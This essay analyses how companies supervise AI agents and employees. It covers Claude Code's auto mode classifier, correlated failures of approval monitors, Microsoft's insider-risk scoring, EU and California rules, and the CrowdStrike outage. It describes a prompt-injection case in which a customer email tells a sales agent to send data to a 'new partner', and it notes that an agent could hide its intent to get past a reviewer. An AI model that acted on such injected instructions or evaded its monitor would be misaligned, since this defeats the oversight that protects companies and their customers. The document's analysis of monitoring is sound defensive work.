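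### Who should supply the supervisor

Gartner wants companies to use a supervisor independent of the agent's vendor, mainly so it can cover agents on every platform. Orchid Security, writing in The Hacker News, acknowledges that supervisors built into one platform are often easier to turn on and can act more immediately.

A vendor can reply that its own supervisor has better context, because the vendor controls the program that runs the agent and can collect facts just before a decision. Anthropic relied mainly on this kind of context when it hardened auto mode against Apollo's attacks.

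This is a good reason to give the supervisor context, but a weaker reason to use the vendor's own supervisor. Anthropic didn't test an outside supervisor given the same facts, and hooks let a host send context to an outside guardian too. An outside product may also have information that a coding tool lacks, such as the employee's role or the company's label on a file, so the choice depends partly on whether detailed information about the task or about the company matters more.

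Buying the supervisor from a different company than the agent does little by itself to prevent shared mistakes. Leading models from different companies made the same mistakes about as often as models from one company, and a supervisor sold as "independent" may even call the same model as the agent, so buyers should ask which model it uses. A different company does bring wider reach and different commercial incentives, since the agent's vendor wants few interruptions, while a security vendor wants to show that its product blocks things.

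Choosing a different model is worth somewhat more. The agent is then not supervised by a copy of itself, and the company may avoid a few points of the leniency models show toward others in their family. In the example with a correlation of 0.39, a second strong model still cut the misses from 17 to 8, which could justify its price where a leak would be very expensive. But the company shouldn't buy it expecting the misses to fall to 3.

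Models trained on different data might make more independent errors, but a buyer can rarely inspect that data and can't be sure that a difference would help. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim gave three small models extra training on human preferences to see whether this would make their errors more alike. The correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this kind of training alone doesn't seem to explain why the leading models err together, and the cause is still unknown.

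The best way to reduce shared mistakes is to give supervisors separate evidence, which a company can often do without a new vendor. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) finds that approvers reading separate records fail together less than extra approvers reading the same one. For example, if the sales agent receives a customer email with instructions to send the table to a "new partner", every supervisor that relies on the email may wrongly accept the recipient as a partner. A fixed rule could check the recipient against the company's own list of partners, which doesn't depend on the email.

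By this standard, auto mode has some independence from Claude even though the same company makes both, because its classifier never reads the email. The Codex reviewer shares more of its agent's evidence. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer isn't meant to protect against an agent that strategically hides its intent, which could write a request that looks harmless.

Checking separate records helps only when one of them contains the answer. A supervisor can use a partner list to catch a wrong destination, but no database records whether an employee who asked for "a summary of the accounts" meant to include every region. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined were similar mistakes about what the user had consented to. Another model would have to guess from the same few words, so asking the employee is a better second check.

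A company can measure what a second supervisor would add by testing it on the planted actions that the first one missed. Suppose the first missed 85 of 500. One candidate catches 425 of the 500 but only 10 of those 85, while another catches 300 of the 500, including 50 of the 85. The candidate that catches 300 adds more protection, provided the company can tolerate its false blocks.

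## When the supervisor judges employees

When a supervisor blocks the sales agent's export, it also stops the work of the employee who asked for it, even if they had a good reason to want the whole customer table. Many companies also run monitoring tools that assess employees directly. These tools record what people do with files, email and devices, and compute a risk score that rises as someone's recent behavior looks more suspicious. When the score is high enough, the person automatically loses some of their access.

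The supervisor and the monitoring tool can also affect each other. Oswal and Cadeddu warned that an agent working under an employee's account leaves log entries that look like the employee's own. If the agent downloads 3,000 customer files overnight to write a summary, the monitoring tool may record this as the employee copying the customer list and raise the employee's score.

### From signals to a restricted account

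Microsoft introduced a well-documented tool of this kind, Adaptive Protection, as part of its data-security suite, Purview (Microsoft, 2023). Companies have been able to use the tool's risk levels to control access to applications since July 2024, according to Microsoft's *Insider Risk condition in Conditional Access is GA* (2024). Microsoft's *Help dynamically mitigate risks with Adaptive Protection* explains how the tool works.

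The company first chooses whom to monitor and which activities count as risky, such as emailing people outside the company or copying files to a USB drive. The quick setup covers all users and looks for signs of a data leak. The software rates the severity of each activity and raises the rating if the person is doing more than they usually do in a day. It then groups related activity into what Microsoft calls an insight. If someone downloads ten sensitive files from one site in a day, that is one insight with ten events.

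Insights determine a person's risk level. Under the quick setup, one high-severity activity puts a person at the "minor" level, and two put them at "moderate". "Elevated" requires three high-severity sequences, which are chains of steps that look like someone taking data out of the company. By default, the software checks the past seven days. A company can instead base the levels on alerts, in which case a single high-severity alert can be enough for "elevated".

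The level then changes what the person can do. At the elevated level, one set of rules can stop the person from saving or sharing sensitive data, and another can lock them out of Office 365 applications. The company also keeps anything they delete from their mailbox or shared folders for 120 days. The levels update continuously, and the restrictions change with them without anyone having to approve it. However, Microsoft's quick setup creates the blocking rules in a test mode that only records what they would have done, and an administrator has to turn them on. Elsewhere, Microsoft recommends that customers enable the access condition that depends on the risk level.

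A level lasts seven days by default, or longer if the person meets the criteria again. It ends early if an investigator dismisses the alert, closes the case or cancels the level by hand. A company can turn off the first two triggers, so that an employee keeps the level and any restrictions attached to it even after an investigator has dismissed the alert or closed the case. Cancelling a level by hand doesn't remove the alerts and cases that led to it.

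Administrators get an email about the first alert, and investigators can open a page showing the person's level, recent activity and reset date. The employee may see a warning or a short tip about handling data when they try to share a file. Microsoft describes no message that tells employees their level, which activities led to it or when it will end. A company might reasonably keep quiet while it investigates, since a thief who learns their level could destroy evidence. But employees who can't open their email already know something is wrong, and the company's silence then mostly prevents innocent people from explaining themselves.

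By default, the software replaces names with pseudonyms for investigators, which may stop an investigator's opinion of a colleague from influencing the case. But the real names still appear in the rules that control access to applications and in related data-loss alerts. Companies can also assign the same risk levels to agents, so one scheme can cover an agent and the employee it works for.

### Five thieves and a hundred innocent people

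Suppose a company has 10,000 staff and five of them are stealing data. Its monitoring tool detects 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The expected numbers are:

- thieves restricted = 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- innocent people restricted = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The company finds four or five thieves and restricts about 100 innocent people, so only about 1 in 23 restricted employees has done anything wrong. This happens because thieves are rare, and the same kind of low base rate made most of a supervisor's blocks wrong. These error rates are invented, and a real tool could do better or worse.

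The total also depends on how often the tool reassesses staff. If it flags 1% of innocent staff each week, and the errors are independent, about 41% of them will lose some access at least once in a year. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, because the tool would keep flagging people who move many files every month, such as those who prepare audits or assemble large bids. Fewer people would then be affected, but they would lose access repeatedly for doing their jobs.

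With a stricter threshold, the company would restrict fewer innocent employees but also find fewer thieves. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%, it would restrict about ten innocent people and find three of the five thieves.

Human review is a better remedy here than it was for agents. At half an hour each, a security analyst could review all 104 or so flagged employees in about 52 hours, while a company with 1,000 busy agents could need 2,800 hours of review every day. The volume of decisions was one of the main arguments for letting a model decide about agents, but it is a weak argument for letting a score decide about people. Microsoft already lets companies wait until someone has confirmed the alert before assigning a level.

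Speed is a stronger argument, because a thief could copy the customer table before an analyst reads the alert. But the company could block that transfer at once and leave the rest of the account open until someone has looked at the case. This protects the table almost as well and does much less harm to an innocent employee.

### What a wrong restriction costs

A wrongly blocked agent usually tries another route and loses a few seconds, but a salesperson locked out of their email and documents for a week may miss a bid deadline and lose the commission. Colleagues notice, and the manager may wonder what the person did. A message from that manager asking for the files could help clear the salesperson, but it may be in the locked mailbox. If the alert stays on record, the next investigator may take a second alert more seriously, even though the first was a mistake.

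Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples of workers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* and found more stress among monitored workers and no evidence of better performance. Workers' attitudes were more positive when employers monitored openly and less invasively. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) also found, in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior*, that monitored workers were slightly less satisfied and more stressed, and slightly more likely to do things that hurt the employer, such as wasting time or breaking rules.

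These effects are small. The correlations are around 0.1, so monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation between workers. Most of the studies also concern performance monitoring, such as counting keystrokes or recording calls, and few of those tools could lock anyone out. A score that can lead to someone losing email access might cause more stress, or perhaps less if people rarely think about it.

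The evidence on trust is weaker. In *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace*, a survey of Australian employees, Holland, Cooper and Hecker (2015) found that employees under more extensive monitoring trusted management less. The link held only for manual workers, and a survey can't show whether monitoring reduced trust or workplaces with less trust monitored more.

Studies have found that monitoring can either increase or reduce misconduct. In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) gave people a task on which they could cheat, and those who believed they were being monitored cheated more. The researchers suggest that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied software that looked for signs of staff theft in 392 restaurants.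 After the restaurants began using it, losses from theft fell by about a fifth and revenue rose by about 7%.

The restaurant result is closer to insider-risk monitoring, because the software looked for specific signs of theft in real workplaces. But the software reported suspicious transactions to managers and didn't lock waiters out of the till, so the result supports monitoring for theft but not automatic restrictions.

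### What a person is owed that an agent isn't

A company can pause, rerun or replace an agent without owing it an explanation. Employees have contracts, legal rights and reputations that affect their future jobs. They are also owed an explanation of decisions about them, partly because they may know something that isn't in the logs, and asking them is the quickest way to find out.

Asking employees to explain suspicious behavior matters most when the behavior is legitimate but unwelcome to the company. In 2023, Tesla reported that two former employees had taken personal data on more than 75,000 people and passed it to the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*. The leaked files also contained customers' complaints about the cars' driver-assistance system, and the newspaper made those complaints public. A risk score would show only that someone had taken a large amount of data. Whether that person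 was a thief, a whistleblower or some of both depends on what they took and why, and a company has a conflict of interest when it judges someone who exposed it.

Security staff can fairly reply that insiders do serious harm, often without exceeding their permissions. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer data. The theft affected nearly 70,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. Support staff need to look up customers, so checking their permissions alone would probably have approved many of the lookups. The customers had rights too, and many would presumably have accepted some monitoring of support staff to protect their data.

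They also point out that without a score, a manager decides whom to suspect. Managers are slow and may be biased. In a hiring experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 fictitious résumés. Those with names common among white Americans got 50% more callbacks than otherwise similar ones with names common among Black Americans. A score that counts downloads the same way for everyone leaves less room for such prejudice.

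Scoring employees' activity doesn't remove bias altogether, because people still choose whom to monitor and which activities count as risky. A rule against large downloads at night would most affect night workers and parents who finish their work after their children are asleep. Still, a company can test a score for such patterns much more easily than it can test a manager's hunches. This is a good argument for using scores to decide whose activity deserves a closer look, but a much weaker one for letting a score lock people out before anyone has reviewed what they did.

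### European rules on automated decisions

In the European Union, the main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

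In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. The court rejected the agency's argument that the lender had made the decision. An employer might similarly argue that an employee's risk score is only information and that the decision comes later.

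A score that triggers a lockout is an easier case in one respect, because no lender or manager decides whether to act on it. The administrator who set the threshold months earlier didn't consider this employee. SCHUFA matters more when a manager fires someone after seeing a high score. If the manager relied heavily on the score and checked little else, the employee can argue that the score was itself the decision.

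Dutch courts have ruled on automated dismissal. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers said software had made the decisions. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's claim that its staff had made them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 and found that Uber hadn't shown that human involvement was much more than symbolic. An employer that wants to rely on human review therefore needs evidence that the reviewer did more than confirm the software's result.

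Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify several digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labor, objects that the Commission wants to replace the general ban on solely automated decisions with something looser. The member states in the Council were less willing to rewrite the article. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early Council draft that, by its reading, appeared to remove the change to the article's basic structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

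A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, restates the right but makes the contract exception easier to use. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would help employers who want automatic lockouts, because employees could no longer win by pointing out that a human could have decided instead, which is nearly always true. Under the draft, companies should still choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The draft would also relax the duty to tell people how a company uses their data, but not in employment, so employers would still have to inform staff about monitoring.

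None of this is law yet. Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported on 24 November that the Council had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and that talks can begin only when the European Parliament has adopted its own. Until the two agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

Two other EU laws deal specifically with work. The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps such as Uber, whether or not they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. If an automated system supported the decision, the worker must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and can request a human review. The directive gives no equivalent right to an office worker whose employer locks them out.

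The AI Act covers employment more broadly. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. A tool that scores employees' conduct appears to fit, although a vendor could argue that its purpose is to protect data. Employers will have to inform workers before using a high-risk system on them and assign competent people to oversee it. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the amendment's adoption to 29 June 2026. An employee restricted in December 2026 can't yet rely on these duties.

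### California's limits on discipline by score

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and possible penalties.

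California's definition of an automated decision system clearly covers risk scores. As quoted in National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, it includes software that produces "a score, classification, or recommendation" to assist or replace human judgement in ways that materially affect people. The article gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence. If a reviewer finds from the file that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's output to discipline them.

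When an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate its output. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact. On request, it must also describe the employee's data that the system used. These duties come after the decision, so the law doesn't require an employer to announce in advance that it scores people.

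The human check could also be weaker than it sounds. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the reviewer may use either the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records and witness interviews. A reviewer who reads only the download logs behind the score will see the same downloads and may never learn that a manager had asked for them. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill was stricter and required an independent investigation, with evidence such as managers' evaluations, interviews and the worker's own output.

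Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and job assignments, and usually required employers to give notice before using the software. HR Dive quotes his objection that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The narrower law is easier for employers to follow, but it leaves out many decisions that a score can influence.

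Two National Law Review articles give different start dates for the law, 1 January 2027 and 1 July 2027. With either date, an employee dismissed in December 2026 can't use it. From January 2027, a separate law, Assembly Bill 1883, will bar employers from using AI surveillance to infer employees' emotions, with an exception for safety. A monitoring tool that raised someone's score because their emails sounded angry could break that rule.

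### Whether a week without access is significant

Many of these protections apply only if the decision is serious enough. Dismissal clearly qualifies, but Adaptive Protection might remove only some of an employee's access for a week, which may not qualify.

The first Amsterdam ruling favors employers on this point. Uber's software had also temporarily blocked drivers when it detected possible fraud, and the District Court held that such a block wasn't significant enough for Article 22 because it had no lasting effect. But this was a lower court's ruling on particular short blocks, and it predates SCHUFA. In their guidelines, European data-protection authorities use a wider test, asking whether a decision significantly affects a person's circumstances, behavior or choices, whether its effects are prolonged, and whether it excludes or discriminates against the person. The Platform Work Directive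 goes further for app workers by requiring a human to decide even on restrictions and suspensions.

For an ordinary employee, the answer probably depends on what the restriction stops them from doing:

| What happens to the employee | Article 22 of the GDPR | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| The software blocks one file transfer | Very unlikely to apply | Very unlikely to apply |
| The employee can't share sensitive files for a week | May apply if the job depends on sharing them | Unlikely, unless the employer uses it as a penalty |
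| The employee loses email and documents for a week | Has a good case, stronger if pay or a deadline suffers | Unclear, since the employer can call it a security measure |
| A manager dismisses the employee mainly because of the score | Applies if the human review was only symbolic | Applies, and a human must corroborate the score |

The third row is the hardest case. Treating the week-long lockout as significant seems the better reading of Article 22, although neither SCHUFA nor the Uber rulings settles it. A week is long enough to lose a client, and the restriction can be renewed if the software flags the person again. An employer could reply that a salaried employee still gets paid, unlike a blocked driver, but being unable to do most of your job, when your colleagues can see it, is more than an inconvenience.

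In California, the difficulty is deciding what counts as "discipline". The earlier version of SB 947 also covered "deactivation", but summaries of the signed law mention only discipline and dismissal. A week's unpaid suspension would presumably be discipline. A week without email at full pay might not be, even if it led to a poor evaluation that led to dismissal. The employer might then say that it relied on the evaluation and not primarily on the score.

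A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by having an analyst talk to the employee and the manager before a general lockout begins. If the analyst has the authority to refuse the lockout, and sometimes uses it, the decision no longer depends only on the score.

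## How power gathers in the supervising system

Software that can stop an agent or lock an employee out of email has power over both, even though it has no aims of its own, because its decisions determine what they can do next. Companies also have practical reasons to keep letting it decide more.

### Four powers and how they grow

A supervisor needs context to judge an action, so each serious mistake is a reason to give it more information. Anthropic added facts about code repositories to auto mode, and the classifier now also reviews every message that Claude sends to another agent, according to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026. Each addition makes sense by itself, but a supervisor that covers a whole company could end up with a fuller record of what people are working on than any manager has. Anthropic's classifier still doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages that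 the agent reads, which limits this growth.

The supervisor also interprets the company's rules. Anthropic's configuration guide tells administrators to write entries in ordinary prose, as they would describe their systems to a new engineer. This is easier than writing thousands of exact rules, but every loose phrase leaves a decision to the model. The supervisor also interprets limits that users set in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the classifier must find that sentence in the transcript at every check, and Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A model can also help write the rules. One command has Claude Code draft a description of which systems to trust, based on the project and recent sessions, and the user accepts or discards the draft as a whole.

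The supervising system's power to stop work grows as companies come to depend on agents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, one engineer's agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. At Garner Health, a manager says the engineering department's standard way of working is "really only possible because of auto mode". Anthropic chose to present these satisfied customers, but they show why the power is hard to take back. Garner Health can switch auto mode off with one setting, but it would then have to reorganize how its engineers work.

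Finally, the supervisor produces much of the record that people later use to judge it. If it wrongly allows the customer export, the log shows an approved action that looks like thousands of others. Records of refusals can also lack detail. Anthropic says that in most sessions a denial now comes with the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", and no written explanation, so a reviewer can see which rule the classifier applied but not why. When the classifier fails to produce a usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action without adding it to the list of recent denials, so a count of blocked actions based on that list would be too low.

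By default, the classifier blocks Claude from writing to its own session transcripts, which protects the record from the agent. A company can also use a hook to save the exact command behind each denial, so it has evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier's label.

### Who holds the power

The model has the least control over its own role, but it has discretion wherever the rules are vague. If a rule forbids "sharing sensitive data with outsiders", the model decides whether a list of customer names is sensitive and whether a contractor is an outsider. Nobody chose those answers in advance, and people may not notice them until a blocked request causes trouble.

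The security team decides what the model has to enforce. It says which storage folders count as company property, which actions need a person's approval, and often which employees the monitoring tools cover. These choices can affect people in ways that have little to do with security. For example, a rule against sending pay data outside the company protects employees' privacy, but it also stops someone from using an agent to collect evidence for a claim of unequal pay. An employee who sees only "blocked by policy" can't tell whether the team overlooked that effect or was asked to block such claims.

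The vendor has less knowledge of any one company but influences all of its customers at once. It chooses the model, writes the instructions that customers can't edit, and sets the defaults that apply when nobody has made a choice. In auto mode, the division looks like this:

| Decision | Anthropic | The company's administrators | An individual developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the classifier reads actions and consent | Writes the fixed instructions | Can't edit them | Can't edit them |
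| What to trust, block and allow | Writes and updates the default lists | Can add to the lists or replace them | Can add entries, but can't remove the administrators' |
| Which mode a session starts in | Sets the built-in default | Can set a different one | Can switch during a session |
| Whether auto mode is available | Can turn it off from its servers | Can turn it off for everyone | Can choose not to use it |
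| How many blocks pause auto mode | Fixes the limits at 3 in a row or 20 in total | Can't change them | Can't change them |

Developers have more power than the table shows. At launch, a customer could fill in three lists in the instructions. There are now four, because Anthropic has split the block rules into hard rules, which nothing overrides, and soft rules, which an exception or a clear request from the user can override. A developer's exception can therefore override a soft rule that the company set. An administrator who wants a limit that developers can't override has to use a hard rule or, better, a fixed rule that blocks the action before the classifier receives it.

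### How auto mode became the default

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview that Team customers could turn on. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps in the next week on Pro, Max and Team plans.

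In August, Anthropic gave administrators at large customers more time to review the change by leaving auto mode optional on Enterprise plans and for customers who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider. It also promised to notify Enterprise administrators before changing their default. Anthropic's documentation still listed manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise sessions on 23 September, but that had changed by 24 November. Anthropic says that, starting with version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, auto mode is the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions and the VS Code editor on every plan, including Enterprise. Sessions still start in manual mode for organizations with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, though users can switch.

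Administrators have to disable auto mode to keep developers from using it, because developers may switch to it themselves even if sessions start in manual mode. Administrators can also keep auto mode but require a person's approval for certain commands. Vorwerck reports that a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people, while engineers at Nuro ban the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it.

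Auto mode is optional, but someone has to opt out of it. Anthropic also encourages people to switch to it. Claude Code asks many users who had chosen another default whether they want to change it. In manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and turn on auto mode, so users who are tired of prompts see the offer when it is most attractive.

At launch, auto mode's rules blocked an agent from what Anthropic called "pushing directly to main", which means changing a team's main copy of the code without a separate review. By October, Anthropic's guide listed pushes to any branch of the current repository, including main, among the actions allowed by default. Customers who use the built-in rules get such changes with new releases. Those who replace a list of rules with their own avoid these changes but also miss any new protections.

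This change may be harmless. The classifier still checks what the push contains, and many companies protect the main branch on the server, a protection that auto mode doesn't override. An administrator can also require approval for each push. But the rule in the guide matches only commands that begin with "git push", and Claude can write the same command in other ways. A company that relied on the original block would have to notice its removal and choose a replacement that covers every form of the command.

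Anthropic's best defense is that the vendor chooses every default, including the old one, manual approval. Under that default, a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks switched off, and users approved 97% of prompts. A company with no security team probably gets more protection from a default that Anthropic maintains than from settings nobody has changed. But this defense holds only while the default stays good, so customers now also have to keep checking it.

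Vendors can also gain power when their product is good enough that customers stop building their own. Before auto mode came out, an engineer at Nuro had built a prototype supervisor that sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90%, and asked a person on Slack about the rest. Vorwerck reports that he shelved it after auto mode's release. This was a reasonable use of his time, but Nuro gave up a supervisor that would have changed only when Nuro changed it.

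### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is the clearest precedent for a trusted security system failing everywhere at once. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on each of a customer's computers, where it watches for attacks and can block them. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it can observe nearly everything, but an error there can crash the whole computer.

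At 04:09 UTC that day, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers an update with new patterns for detecting suspicious behavior. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of pattern introduced in February, which had 21 fields although the software on the computer supplied only 20 values. This caused no problem until July because every pattern of that type accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the new patterns required a specific value there, so the software tried to read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

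CrowdStrike had a separate program that checked updates before release, but that program also assumed that 21 values would be available. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the update because it trusted this checker, an earlier stress test, and previous successful updates of the same type. Customers could already keep the main software one or two versions behind, but that control didn't cover pattern updates. Customers who stayed behind still got the faulty update if their version dated from February or later and their computers were online.

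The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. VentureBeat reports 5,078 canceled flights.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which was too late for computers that had already crashed. Staff had to start each one in safe mode and delete the faulty file, as GeekWire describes. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, they had to do this by hand unless their company's administrators could automate it. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

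CrowdStrike then fixed the mismatch, added checks for missing values, and hired two outside companies to review its code. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Overhauls Testing and Rollout Procedures to Avoid System Crashes* reports that a CrowdStrike vice president told a US House subcommittee that pattern updates now go out gradually to larger and larger groups. By July 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers could hold a computer at a particular pattern update or give critical machines a later schedule than test machines. The software could also detect repeated crashes and automatically put the computer into safe mode. These are CrowdStrike's own accounts of its improvements, which the next faulty update will test.

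### What carries over to AI supervisors

The outage was caused by an ordinary programming error in software that applied fixed rules, not by an AI model's decision. CrowdStrike says the pattern updates are separate from its AI detection. The outage is therefore not evidence that models make bad decisions, but it suggests that a company can't avoid this kind of failure by using fixed rules instead of a model.

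The risk in a shared update carries over to AI supervisors. Like Falcon, a supervisor can stop work, and its vendor can change it for many customers at once. Customers trust it partly because earlier changes went well. They may also control one route by which changes arrive and overlook another. For example, a company can delay a new version of Claude Code, but Anthropic is moving auto mode's reviews from requests that Claude Code sends to checks that run on the server as part of the session. Anthropic could presumably change those checks without customers installing anything. Customers who know about the relevant setting can opt out of the server checks.

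A failure of auto mode would be less drastic in one way. Claude Code denies any action that gets no verdict, so agents would stall and programmers would lose time, but their computers would still start and they could switch to manual approval.

It could also be worse because a bad judgement is much harder to notice than a crash. At the company whose agents attempt 100 dangerous actions a day, an update that doubled the supervisor's miss rate from 17% to 34% would let through another 17 each day without crashing any computers. Employees might even be pleased, since a more lenient supervisor would probably interrupt them less. A gradual release helps only if someone measures missed dangerous actions in the first group, and these are far harder to measure than the crashes CrowdStrike's engineers had to detect.

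### One judgement everywhere

Even a supervisor that never breaks down can do harm if too many organizations use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) makes the mathematical case with a model of two firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. When both use the algorithm, any good applicant it underrates loses out at both firms. The firms may then hire worse people overall than if each had relied on its own, less accurate judgement. They may still both choose the algorithm, because each does better with it whatever the other firm does.

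That proof concerns firms competing for the same people, and it doesn't apply directly to access decisions, because when one company allows an export, no other company loses anything. In both cases, though, if two organizations use the same model, the second will probably refuse someone whom the first wrongly refused.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman explain why this matters to the person refused. They argue that one employer's arbitrary decision isn't usually a special moral concern, since other employers will decide differently. It becomes one when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, and the same arbitrary reason keeps someone out of a large share of the available jobs.

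An employee's risk score fits this argument only partly. Each employer computes its own score from its own logs, so a bad score doesn't follow someone to a new job the way a poor credit score follows a borrower. But an accountant who downloads hundreds of files before every audit could set off the same default rule at every employer that hasn't changed it.

Outsiders may have a stronger complaint. Suppose a small software supplier publishes a safe installation script, and a widely used supervisor wrongly classifies it as malicious. Agents at hundreds of companies then fail to install the product. Any of those companies could list the supplier as trusted, but most would never learn that the block was a mistake. The supplier would have fewer customers and might not know about the blocks. A large competitor would have less trouble, because more companies would already have listed it as trusted.

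A supervisor that blocks an agent may wrong the employee who needs the agent's work, though it doesn't wrong the agent itself. If Claude tries a different route after a wrong block, the same classifier decides whether to allow that route too. The employee can sometimes clear the block by naming the exact action, or do the work by hand. Manual work remains an alternative only while someone at the company still knows how to do it and has the necessary access.

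### The precedent of identity providers

Companies already accept concentrated power over access. Most large companies use an identity provider, a service that checks who someone is and logs them in to many applications. Microsoft and Okta sell well-known ones. If the service refuses an employee's login, the employee may lose email, the sales database and payroll at once, and an outage can lock out the whole staff in the same way.

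Companies accept this because the alternative is usually worse. With separate accounts, each application's administrator applies the rules differently, and nobody can be sure that every account is closed when someone leaves. With central control, the company can set one rule, cut off a person everywhere in minutes, and check in one place who had access. The argument for central control is at least as strong for agents. If an attacker took over the sales agent, a company that kept its keys in separate configuration files would have to find them all while the agent went on copying records.

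A second route also helps attackers. If the company had five independent supervisors on five routes to the customer table, each with a miss rate of 17% and a false-block rate of 0.4%, and any one of them could approve a request, a harmless request could almost always get through. But a dangerous request that tried every route would succeed about 61% of the time (1 − 0.83⁵), compared with 17% on a single route. Correlated errors would reduce both effects. For exports of customer data, one well-guarded route is better because a delayed export usually does far less harm than a leak.

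The comparison with identity providers is imperfect, though, because they mostly check facts, such as whether the password is right, the device is registered and the employee belongs to the sales group. Someone else can repeat those checks and should get the same result. A supervising model has to decide what the employee meant by "a summary of the accounts", and another run of the same model might decide differently, so central control brings less consistency than it does for logins. The audit is also weaker if the log records only the name of a rule.

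The precedent therefore supports a central switch for cutting off agents and a central log much better than it supports one model interpreting every request. A company can have the switch and the log without the single model. Its sales and finance departments could use different supervisors while the security team kept the ability to disable any agent immediately. The departments might get different answers to the same question, and the security team would have two products to maintain. But a bad update to the sales supervisor would leave finance working.

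## Limiting and checking the supervisor

Companies supervise agents because models make mistakes and attackers can mislead them. The supervisor is also a model, so it seems to need supervision for the same reasons, as would any model added to supervise it. A company can't keep adding supervisors forever, and adding a few helps little if they all miss the same problems.

People can supervise people without this problem, partly because a manager who approves a bad export may lose a bonus, a reputation or a job. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that companies can build some of these pressures into software, for example by requiring an independent approval, but that an agent has no career or professional duty. A supervising model has neither, so the chain of supervision has to end in something other than a model, such as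 fixed rules, people who audit a sample of decisions, or examiners from outside the company.

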